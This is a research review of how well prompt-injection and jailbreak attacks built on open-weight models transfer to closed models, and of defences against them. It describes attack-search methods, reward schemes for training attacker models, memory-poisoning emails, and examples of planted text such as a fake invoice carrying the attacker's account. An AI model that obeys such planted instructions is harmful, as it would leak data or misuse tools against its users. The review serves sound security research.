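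GPT-5 does sometimes follow planted text, despite the near-zero transfer rate. Hofer and colleagues also ran TAP, which has a language model write the attacks, directly against GPT-5, and about 5% of attempts succeeded. Universal attacks worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs, and single-task attacks on about 14%. Universal attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time when GPT-5 wrote them, but 0.4% of the time when GPT-5-mini did.

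The texts that worked also differed between the two models. On Qwen3-4B, a message posing as an urgent order from an administrator often worked on the first try. GPT-5 mostly ignored these orders and continued with the user's task. It was more likely to obey text that seemed to be part of the task, such as a bill with the attacker's account in the payment details, or a notice that the calendar would accept no new entries until someone deleted a certain file. A search on Qwen3-4B can stop once it finds a crude trick, so it may end before finding the kind of text that works on GPT-5.

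Even the universal attacks that TAP developed on GPT-5 never worked on the travel tasks, which the search had not used, though they did work on new combinations of office, banking and Slack tasks.

### Attackers trained on open-weight models

Wen and colleagues take a different approach in RL-Hammer. They use reinforcement learning to train a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to rewrite the attacker's instruction into a successful attack. A well-defended target gives the attacker too little feedback to learn from, while an easy one tends to teach it tricks that work only there. So they train on an easy and a robust model at the same time, with this reward:

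- 1 if the attack works on both models
- α if it works only on the robust model
- 1 − α if it works only on the easy model
- 0 if it works on neither

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. The attacker can start by learning on the easy model and still gains more when one of its attacks also works on the robust one. Wen and colleagues also drop the usual penalty on the attacker for drifting from its original way of writing, which had slowed learning.

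The attacks are still readable. A trained attacking model usually converges on one pattern, often a few fixed sentences before and after the instruction. Wen and colleagues point out that someone could then discard the model and reuse the sentences, much like a universal string.

The main tests of RL-Hammer used InjecAgent. This benchmark is easier for the attacker than AgentDojo because the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. In the results below, the first two columns are for attackers trained only on open-weight models. The last column is for attackers that could also practise on the target, so it doesn't measure transfer. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a version of Llama with extra training to ignore instructions in data.

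| Target | Trained on Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on Llama-3.1-8B and Meta-SecAlign-8B | Trained on the target as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 41% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 11% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 1% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 36% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 11% | 77% |

Adding a hardened source model greatly improved transfer to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly improved it to the GPT-5 models. Perhaps an attacker trained against one defence learns tricks that also get past other companies' defences. But each column of transfer results seems to come from a single trained attacker, and Wen and colleagues found that different random starting points led to different tricks. A second attacker trained the same way might have done well on Gemini and badly on Claude.

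Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. For comparison, the best transferred GCG strings in the same study succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 1% on GPT-4o.

A newer closed model gave a similar result. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the RL-Hammer recipe to train an attacker against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. The attacker succeeded on 95% of InjecAgent's goals against that model, but on only 1% against OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna. Attackers trained against versions of GPT-OSS-20B with added defences reached 6% on Luna. This fits the idea that attacks transfer better from hardened models, though with 100 goals the difference between one success and six could be chance. An attacker trained directly against Luna reached 36%.

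The attacker trained on Luna also succeeded on 76% of goals against Llama-3.3-70B, which it had not been trained on. Attacks seem to transfer much more easily from a robust model to a weak one than the reverse, but someone who can only train on open-weight models usually has to transfer attacks from a weak model to a robust one.

### Closed models as sources

Some of the highest transfer rates for agents come from attacks developed on closed models. These results are less informative about what an attacker can do with open weights, but they help show when attacks transfer.

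*Learning to Inject* reports both query-based and transfer results for its reinforcement-learning method, AutoInject. The main results come from attacks that could query the target up to 260 times per task pair. AutoInject broke 58% of pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.49% on GPT-5-nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best hand-written templates. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger version of the hardened Llama model, it broke 21.88% (seven of 32 pairs).

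The researchers optimized strings on GPT-5-nano, using five banking task pairs, and sent them to other models without further queries. In one test, the attacker always had the same goal while the agent worked through 16 banking tasks. The other test used eight task pairs from all four of AgentDojo's settings. They compared the strings with an RL-Hammer attacker trained on 114 banking tasks.

| Target | AutoInject, one goal | RL-Hammer, one goal | AutoInject, eight mixed pairs | RL-Hammer, eight mixed pairs |
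|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano (source) | Not reported | Not reported | 10.0% | 25.0% |

AutoInject's two results on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.7% and 55.8%, differ too much for either to be a useful estimate of how well the method transfers to that model. The first test had only one goal, which may be one that Gemini rarely carries out, and the second had only eight task pairs. RL-Hammer's 25.0% on GPT-5-nano comes entirely from the two banking pairs among those eight, which resemble the tasks it was trained on. The researchers report that several of AutoInject's leads over RL-Hammer are statistically significant, but those tests compare repeated training runs on the same few tasks, so they are weak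 evidence about other tasks.

It is also unclear how much the optimized strings contributed. AutoInject appends each string to a fixed message written to look like it came from the user, and the transfer tests have no result for that message alone. A very similar message with no string appended succeeded on 23.6% of all AgentDojo pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22.9% with GPT-4o-mini.

The same problem affects the study's most striking example, a nonsense string built around a misspelled word from church music. It succeeded on 70 of the 949 pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the message alone would be expected to succeed on about 224. The researchers also suspect the word came from examples in the attacking model's prompt rather than from the training.

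When the strings did succeed on Gemini in the mixed test, they usually disrupted the agent's work. The agent completed the user's own task in only 6.7% of runs, compared with 50% without an attack, so a user might well notice that something had gone wrong.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, ran a much larger test on newer models. They trained an attacker on three closed OpenAI models in order of increasing resistance, ending with GPT-5.6 Terra, and then tried it on six models that it had never practised on. The test used 560 cases from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo with more open-ended tasks. These are the results for four of the six:

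| Target | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Before its training, the same attacking model had almost no success on any of these targets, so what it learned on OpenAI's models carried over to other companies' models. The attacker writes new text for every case, so this isn't quite the same as sending one fixed string. Its training also requires a great many queries to closed models.

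Yin and colleagues found that RL-Hammer scored 0% on GPT-5.6 Luna even after training against it, whereas Shilov and colleagues got 36%. The two teams used different benchmarks and trained with different easy models, so RL-Hammer's score on Luna means little without the details of the test.

### Two siblings and four kinds of memory

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, two models from the same release, where one might expect transfer to be easiest. The attack targets agents that keep memories between conversations. The attacker sends an email that plants an instruction in the agent's memory. The instruction has no effect until the user brings up a sensitive subject, such as their taxes. It is then meant to make the agent send the user's message to the attacker.

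An automated search refined the emails against GPT-5-mini, and the researchers then sent the refined emails unchanged to GPT-5. In both cases, the user raised the sensitive subject after 100 harmless sessions.

| How the agent remembers | GPT-5-mini (source) | GPT-5 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| It edits a list of facts about the user | 15% | 5% |
| A separate model extracts facts from each exchange (Mem0) | 85% | 0% |
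| It searches stored pieces of past conversations | 80% | 70% |
| It keeps recent history in its input | 60% | 35% |

Between the same two models, attacks transfer almost completely with one kind of memory and not at all with another. Das and colleagues suggest that the first two systems need a more precisely worded attack, which the search had fitted to GPT-5-mini. A planted instruction is more likely to reach the model intact from a store of past conversations, which keeps the text largely unchanged, than from Mem0, which summarizes it first.

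The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Das and colleagues report 60 runs for each rate, but every rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 runs. When they shuffled the order of the harmless sessions for another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate with stored conversations had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. The drop from 80% to 70% is therefore too small to interpret, but the drop from 85% to 0% is large enough.

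### Family, size and style

The Qwen results are the best evidence that strings transfer within a model family, and results on Meta's models add some support. Wen and colleagues found that an attacker trained on the smaller Meta-SecAlign model succeeded in 99% of cases against the larger one. Yin and colleagues further trained an attacker on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and its success rate per attempt fell only from 61.9% to 45.4% on the next version, even though Meta had reported that version to be more resistant to prompt injection.

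A shared developer does not guarantee transfer, however. Attacks trained on GPT-OSS-20B almost never worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. Wen and colleagues' attacker for GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92% of cases on that model but in none on GPT-5, whereas Das and colleagues saw up to 70% success with the same pair. Outsiders don't know how similarly OpenAI trains these models, so a shared name may be a poor guide to how closely they are related.

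Model size seems to matter less. Going from Qwen3-32B to a model seven times as large lowered the success rate of single-task strings by only 0.3 percentage points and that of universal strings by 6.4. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training are the main barrier to transfer. But every model they tested outside the Qwen family was a closed commercial one that probably had more training against prompt injection, so their test can't separate the effect of a different model family from that of stronger defenses. Testing the Qwen strings on a small open-weight model from another company would help separate the two.

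Other results suggest that defences account for part of the gap, because attacks transfer between model families when the target is weak enough. Wen and colleagues' attacker for GPT-4o succeeded in 56% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 1% against GPT-5.

Readable text appears to transfer better than nonsense. In the LLMail-Inject contest, people attacked an email assistant, and the organizers later replayed the submissions on models that weren't in the contest. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports success rates of 58% on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22% on GPT-5 at high reasoning. For the two GPT-5 models, the emails were marked as tool output, so the instruction hierarchy should have applied. No attack in this section that was built using only open-weight models did nearly as well on GPT-5.

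Some contest attacks don't transfer, though. Hofer and colleagues cite another public competition in which 95 attacks worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed ones. Comparisons between readable and nonsense attacks are also confounded, because the readable ones came from other source models, other search methods or people. Hofer and colleagues had both kinds for Qwen3-4B, which would have allowed a fairer comparison, but they report rates across the seven models only for the nonsense attacks.

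## Why some strings carry over to another model

An attack string is ordinary text, so any model can take it as input, which helps explain why attacks transfer at all. An attacker with a model's weights can instead directly change the numbers that represent text inside the model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that these attacks jailbroke the language models they targeted but didn't transfer to others. It attributes this to each model representing text in its own way, so a change to one model's internal numbers has no fixed meaning in another.

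A string that works on one model may fail on another. The nonsense strings that Hofer and colleagues optimized on Qwen3-4B often worked on larger Qwen models but hardly ever on closed ones. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by how similar two models are, whether one learned from the other's answers, what a string does to a model's activations, and how narrowly the search defines success. Measuring similarity or activations requires the weights of both models, so direct tests of those two explanations cover only open-weight models. The evidence on the other two explanations includes closed models, but only old ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

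### Similar models

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) starts from the idea that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents text. Two models that represent text in similar ways should share some of those flaws.

To compare two models, they give both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and record each model's activations at the last token, about 80% of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they list the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Each entry in a list is a link from one prompt to another, and

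similarity = (links found in both models) / (links found in at least one model)

The example below has only four prompts, one invented number for each prompt's activations, and one nearest neighbour instead of 100.

| Prompt | Position in model X | Nearest in X | Position in model Y | Nearest in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 0 | Cake recipe | 0 | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | 1 | Bread recipe | 10 | Bread recipe |
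| Poem | 5 | Letter | 25 | Cake recipe |
| Letter | 6 | Poem | 45 | Poem |

Three of the five different links appear in both models: bread to cake, cake to bread, and letter to poem. The similarity is therefore 3/5, or 0.6. The positions in model Y are much further apart, but this doesn't affect the score, because the measure depends only on which prompts are closest. It can therefore compare models of different sizes or with different tokenizers. In the real test, two models with unrelated lists would score about 0.005, and Angell and colleagues rarely saw a score above 0.5.

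One study tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs, and collected ten replies to each input from every model. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores. It succeeds on the target model if its best reply scores at least 0.5.

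The study measures transfer by how well an input's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen input that broke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

Across the 380 pairs of models, this value was never low when the two models were very similar. Some dissimilar pairs had high values too, and in a later talk Angell (2026) called the correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 are that large, which makes just 15 different pairs. (The 380 counts each pair twice, once in each direction, although the researchers averaged the two directions.)

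Prediction can be good even when few attacks transfer. If a target resists all but one of 100 jailbreaks, and that one was the strongest on the source model, the measure is 1 although the transfer rate is 1%. The result suggests that an attacker with a similar source model can tell which attacks are worth sending, but not that most of them will work.

Similarity may also be a proxy for similar safety training, since models from the same family tend to be more similar and were probably trained for safety in similar ways. A listener at Angell's talk pointed out that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after its refusal training but respond very differently to harmful ones, a difference the similarity measure would miss.

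Only two of the 33 methods use GCG strings, so the result mostly concerns other kinds of jailbreak. The ICLR 2026 version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* adds that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than cipher-based ones. The researchers think that natural language exploits representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Ciphers may also transfer less often partly because some models fail to decode them. Angell gave an example in which a model misread a request with its vowels removed and offered harmless advice.

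### Making the source more like the target

Angell and colleagues then changed the similarity of some pairs of models to see whether transfer also changed. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). They distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B into Llama-3.2-3B, and Gemma-2-27B into Qwen2.5-14B.

The researchers trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. They never sent the teacher a harmful request at this stage. For the Gemma and Qwen pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two lists of 100 neighbours shared about 59 entries per prompt, up from about 44. For the other pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

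The researchers ran GCG on each student before and after distillation, and sent the strings that worked on the student to its teacher. They sampled ten replies to each string and counted only the most harmful one. Strings found after distillation transferred better in all three student-teacher pairs. Angell described the gain as marginal for the smallest models, almost 50% for larger ones, and more than that for the largest. These are relative increases, so 50% would mean a rise from 20% to 30%, for example.

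This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because transfer between the same two models improved after they became more similar. But distillation may also have changed which attacks the researchers counted. One well-known role-play jailbreak worked very well on Qwen2.5-7B and much less well on Llama-3.1-8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's answers, it began to refuse this jailbreak too. The jailbreak would then no longer count among the attacks that work on Qwen, and the transfer rate of the remaining attacks would be higher even if none of them transferred better than before. The same could have happened with some GCG strings.

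The researchers also compared each student only with the same model before training. They did not train a student on a third model's answers, which would have shown whether the gain depends on the choice of teacher or comes from extra training of any kind.

All the teachers were open-weight models. Distillation requires only a model's answers, so it could in principle work with a closed teacher, but the experiment doesn't show how much an attacker would gain.

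### Source models that learned from closed ones

Some open-weight models were trained on a closed model's answers. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, and Zou and colleagues suggested this as a reason that strings optimized on Vicuna transferred to OpenAI's models. Strings optimized on Vicuna alone almost never worked on Anthropic's Claude models.

This explanation fits the distillation results, and the targets were closed models. It can't be the whole explanation, because strings optimized on Vicuna worked about as often on Google's PaLM 2 as on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though Vicuna hadn't learned from PaLM 2's answers. PaLM 2 had more chances to give a harmful reply in that test, and it may also have had weaker defences than Claude.

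Training on a model's answers also doesn't copy everything about it. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers from the safety-trained chat version. On five sets of harmful requests without attack strings, the new model gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time on average, while the chat version never did. As a group, however, models that had learned to refuse by imitating answers were much easier to break with GCG strings, including transferred ones. A source model can therefore refuse the same plain requests as its teacher and still react differently to an attack string.

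### What a string does inside the model

Strings optimized on the same model also differ greatly in how well they transfer, which comparisons between whole models can't explain. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests, could explain these differences. They ran GCG on four small open-weight models, producing 10,000 strings per model, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each string on the other 99 requests.

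Let v be the refusal direction, a the model's activations for a request alone, and a′ its activations for the same request with a string added. The study uses three measures:

refusal connectivity = a · v

suffix push = a · v − a′ · v

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (a′ − a) at right angles to v

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, v is (1, 0) and a request sits at (4, 1), so its refusal connectivity is 4. A string that moves the activations to (1, 2) has a push of 3 and an orthogonal shift of 1. A second string that moves them to (3.5, 4) has a push of only 0.5 and an orthogonal shift of 3. The second string changes the activations about as much overall as the first, but their component along v only falls from 4 to 3.5, so they still point almost as strongly towards refusal as before.

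Push was the most consistent predictor of success. On Llama-2-7B, when the other two measures were average, an increase of one standard deviation in push was associated with about 37 times the odds of success, enough to raise a 10% chance to about 80%. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same increase was associated with less than three times the odds, enough to raise a 10% chance to about 24%.

On three of the four models, attack strings were significantly less likely to work on requests with high refusal connectivity. Orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original one made little difference.

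Push's ability to predict success is not very surprising, because Ball and colleagues measured push at the end of the input, with the string already in place, when the activations may largely determine whether the model refuses. A better test is whether a search that aims for more push finds better strings. When they added push to GCG's objective on Llama-3.2-1B, the strings' average success rate across 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. Adding orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7% in a smaller test. Both gains are small, each comes from the best of six settings, and the strongest settings made the strings worse.

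These experiments with altered objectives didn't involve a second model. Huang and colleagues' IRIS provides indirect evidence from a closed model. It also steers the search away from the refusal direction, and it made GCG's strings work more often on GPT-4o. But IRIS also changed the response opening that the search aimed for, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the refusal direction.

Ball and colleagues studied transfer between only one pair of models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. Strings from Llama worked on Qwen much more often than the reverse. Push and refusal connectivity again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but too few strings worked from Qwen to Llama to test the predictors in that direction.

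Llama was the harder of the two to break, so the asymmetry matches the pattern in attacks on agents, which also transferred more easily from robust models to weak ones. One possible reason is that a string needs a strong effect to break a robust model, and that effect is more than enough to break a weaker one. Even if this is right, it is unclear why the same jumble of tokens should counteract the refusal directions of both models, since those directions are made up of different numbers.

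Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones, may partly explain why some strings transfer. A GCG string usually sits at the end of the user's message, so only a few template tokens separate it from the reply. Researchers who traced the flow of information through models under attack found that GCG strings influence these last tokens unusually strongly. The strings with the strongest influence also tended to work on the most requests. This finding concerns transfer between requests, but it could also matter for transfer between models if their templates are similar. Yamamura and Ganguli found, for example, that a small change to the template greatly weakened their grade-raising string.

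### Searches that ask for too much

A search that requires too specific a reply can also miss strings that would transfer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, describe two sets of strings, those that break the source model and those that break the target. The attacker wants a string that belongs to both. GCG searches only for strings that make the source model begin its reply with a fixed opening. If the model would naturally begin a harmful answer another way, the search may find only strings that force the fixed opening on that model.

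In the modified method, the input tells the model how to begin its reply, so that the opening is a natural response to the input, and the search scores only the first few tokens of that opening. Later tokens often depend on how a particular model formats its replies, so scoring them fits the search to that model. When told to continue with "Step 1", for instance, Llama-3 tended to put it in bold, while Llama-2 left it plain.

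Universal strings were optimized on 20 requests and tested on 200, and each search was repeated three times. The table compares the new method with a slightly improved version of GCG.

| Tested on | GCG, from Llama-3-8B | New method, from Llama-3-8B | GCG, from Llama-2-7B | New method, from Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 31.5% | 85.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Average of seven other models | 18.4% | 50.3% | 20.5% | 49.9% |
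| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% | 18.7% | 82.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% | 1.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 46.8% | 72.2% | 57.3% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 5.8% | 13.5% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

The averages depend heavily on models with weak defences. On GPT-4, the new method more than doubled GCG's success rate but still failed in at least five of every six attempts.

The strings may also have transferred better because they worked better on the source model. With Llama-3 as the source, success on the source model and average success on the other models both rose about 2.7-fold. With Llama-2 as the source, success rose 1.5-fold on the source model but an average of 2.4-fold on the others.

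Most of the gain came from telling the model how to begin its response. With Llama-3 as the source, this change alone raised the average transfer rate from 18.4% to 44.8%, whereas scoring fewer tokens without it lowered the rate to 14.1%. But such instructions are already common in hand-written jailbreaks, which don't require a search. Yang and colleagues don't report how well the instruction works without an optimized string. In Zou and colleagues' tests, a similar instruction by itself raised GPT-4's rate by about five percentage points, so it could account for a good part of the improvement on GPT-4.

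The best evidence that a narrow objective harms transfer more than it harms success on the original model comes from strings optimized on Llama-3 and sent to Llama-2. With the instruction in place, scoring fewer tokens raised transfer more than fourfold, from 4.7% to 21.0%, while success on Llama-3 rose less than twofold, from 51.0% to 85.2%. But results varied widely between repeated searches, so the size of the difference is uncertain. On the less protected Qwen2-7B, the number of scored tokens made little difference.

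### Failures between closely related models

Meade and colleagues found much less transfer than one might expect from these explanations. They repeated Zou and colleagues' search on the same source models, making three strings with each of three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models. They sent the strings to 13 open-weight models and measured how much each string raised the rate of harmful replies. They tested the strings on the same 25 requests they had used in the search, which should have made the attacks look more effective than they were.

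Some strings worked on Guanaco-7B and on another chat model, MPT-7B-Chat. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. Those three models were trained with preference optimization, in which developers train a model to favour the better of two or more answers instead of only imitating examples. However, some of the strings also failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had only learned from examples. Preference optimization doesn't always prevent transfer. GPT-3.5 also had this training, and Meade and colleagues confirmed that strings transferred to it, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4.

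Using preference-trained models as sources didn't help strings transfer. Strings optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and those optimized on the 13B model failed on the 7B model. This seems to contradict the idea that attacks transfer between similar models, and it differs from the results for the Qwen3 family.

Weak strings may explain some of the conflict. Strings optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's own rate of harmful replies by an average of only four percentage points, so they had little effect that could carry over to a similar model.

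GCG occasionally produces a string that works far better than the rest, as Huang and colleagues found on Llama-2. With three strings per combination, Meade and colleagues could also easily have missed one by chance. They don't deny that transferable strings exist, but they claim that GCG doesn't find them reliably. The wide variation in other studies supports this claim.

A small amount of extra training can also change which strings a search finds. As a defence, *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) chooses 100 rare tokens as traps and fine-tunes a small set of added weights so that a search tends to pick strings containing those tokens. Most of these strings fail, and a filter can recognize the rest by their trap tokens.

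They tested five attacks on each of three open-weight models. On average, the attacks succeeded 53% of the time without the defence and 8.3% with it. With the defence, only 1% of attempts both succeeded and escaped the filter. The fine-tuning had little effect on the models' ordinary abilities. The same search can therefore produce very different strings on two models that perform almost equally well on harmless tasks, at least when someone has trained one of them for that purpose. A developer could use such training to make an open-weight model less useful as a source of attack strings, but only before releasing it, because an attacker who already has the original weights can keep using them.

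## What has made closed models harder to reach by transfer

In Lian and colleagues' test, GCG's strings worked on nearly a third of harmful requests to GPT-4.1 but on none to GPT-5. The attack hadn't changed, so the difference must come from the newer model or the filter around it. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 to resist attacks better. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, and it may resemble the small source models less than its predecessors did. Transfer rates may also look low because researchers have put too little effort into transfer. These explanations are hard to tell apart because providers changed several things at about the same time, and most of the evidence comes from attacks that weren't optimized on an open-weight model.

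### Training on conflicting instructions

OpenAI has described one method of training against attacks in detail. IH-Challenge, which it released in March 2026, is a set of exercises in which a message tries to make the model break an instruction of higher priority. Guo and colleagues used it to train GPT-5-mini further, in these steps:

1. A language model writes an exercise, such as a system message that forbids revealing the PIN 2878, with a blank where the user's message will go. It also writes a short program that decides whether a reply obeyed the system message.
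2. The researchers run each program on sample replies that should pass and others that should fail. They discard exercises whose programs get these wrong and review the rest by hand.
3. During training, an attacking model without safety guardrails fills in the blank. It tries a message on the current version of GPT-5-mini, learns whether the reply passed, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries.
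4. GPT-5-mini answers the final message several times. The program grades the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that passed more likely.

The attacking model's weights never change, but its messages get harder to resist because it revises them against an improving opponent. The exercises are easy apart from the conflict between messages, so a model that fails has nearly always followed the wrong message. Grading by program also avoids using a language-model judge, which a model in training can learn to fool.

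A model could pass many of these exercises by refusing whenever it sees a password, so some exercises only look like conflicts. In one, the system message gives a password and says it isn't confidential, and a refusal counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left out these apparent conflicts, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

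The table shows how often the model kept to the higher-priority instruction. Tensor Trust consists of attacks that people wrote for an online game.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tensor Trust, rule in the system message | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, rule in the developer message | 76% | 91% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
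| Human testers who could revise their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |

The human testers were 127 paid workers who competed for a bonus, usually $510, on each combination of model and task type. They averaged 33 attempts per task on the original model, of which 1.5% succeeded, and 52 on the retrained model, of which 0.4% succeeded.

None of these tests used strings from a gradient search on an open-weight model. The fixed set of prompt injections comes closest, because a fixed attack, like a transferred string, can't adjust to the target model. The retrained model resisted every attack in that set, but people who could revise their attacks still succeeded on nearly 12% of tasks. This kind of training may therefore be especially good at stopping attacks that aren't revised in response to the target model.

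Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker against the improved model. They started from a version of GPT-5 without its safety guardrails, kept the defending model fixed, and rewarded the attacker whenever the program found a violation. The attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually throughout training, though more slowly when a second copy of the defending model checked each reply for violations. The improved model therefore still had weaknesses, but this attacker found them by training against the target itself, while a string from an open-weight model would have to exploit one without that training.

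Hofer and colleagues' strings from Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on the original GPT-5-mini, the model before Guo and colleagues trained it on IH-Challenge, so IH-Challenge can't explain that low rate. Earlier instruction-hierarchy training could, since OpenAI researchers proposed the method in 2024, but nobody has published transfer rates for the same model with and without such training.

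OpenAI's later models have had much more of it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company has trained every production model since GPT-5.3 against progressively stronger automated attackers. GPT-Red, the strongest of these, learns at the same time as the models it attacks, so its weights change too. It could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. After OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts to override higher-priority instructions from the user's position. That figure comes from new test environments but from the same attacker that supplied the training examples, so it says little about unfamiliar attacks. (Meta-SecAlign, an open-weight model with related training, gave way to attackers that could practise on it.)

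### Rates in the 2026 system cards

Companies publish a system card with each major model to report its safety tests. The figures most relevant to transfer come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which uses attacks from public contests in indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on many models. The card leaves out models that the contestants had attacked, because attacks work better on the model they were written for. The benchmark therefore measures direct transfer, but of attacks written by people rather than strings found by automated search.

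The table shows the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

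The drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that newer models resist transferred attacks better, because both faced the same 1,810 attacks. Comparisons between the companies are rougher, because Anthropic's figures come from 1,804 attacks and the models ran with different safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers for cyber and biological risks passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This doesn't explain Fable 5.1's low attack success rate, since attacks succeeded in 0.06% of those runs and 0.07% of the runs Fable 5.1 handled itself.

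A low success rate can also mean that the attacks are old. In earlier results from the same benchmark, reported by The Decoder, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Opus 5 and 2.8% on Fable 5. By September 2026, Anthropic's report included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rates for both models had more than doubled. Anthropic had also changed which classifiers were active during the test, but the new attacks more likely explain the increase.

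OpenAI's internal tests show a similar improvement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a 3.77% success rate for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports 99.79% robustness for GPT-6 Astra, or a 0.21% success rate. Astra also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI generates both kinds of attack with GPT-Red and continued the same training approach for Astra, so these results probably overstate Astra's robustness to outsiders' strings, which might resemble nothing in the training data.

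OpenAI checked for this problem in its jailbreak tests, where half of the fixed prompts came from an attacking model that had not supplied training data. It reports high refusal rates for Astra on these tests. The prompts originally targeted earlier GPT models, so they are also transferred attacks in the broad sense, but the transfer is between models from one company.

Google has published less. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's work on the problem, but VentureBeat found that Google claimed stronger resistance in its Gemini 3 launch materials without giving a number. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists several newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026.

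VentureBeat also warns against ranking companies by their own figures, such as an OpenAI robustness score of 0.963 and an Anthropic attack success rate of 31.5%. OpenAI's score was for known attacks on one type of product, which resemble direct transfer. Anthropic's rate was for an attacker that adapted to the model in 129 browser environments, which is unlike direct transfer.

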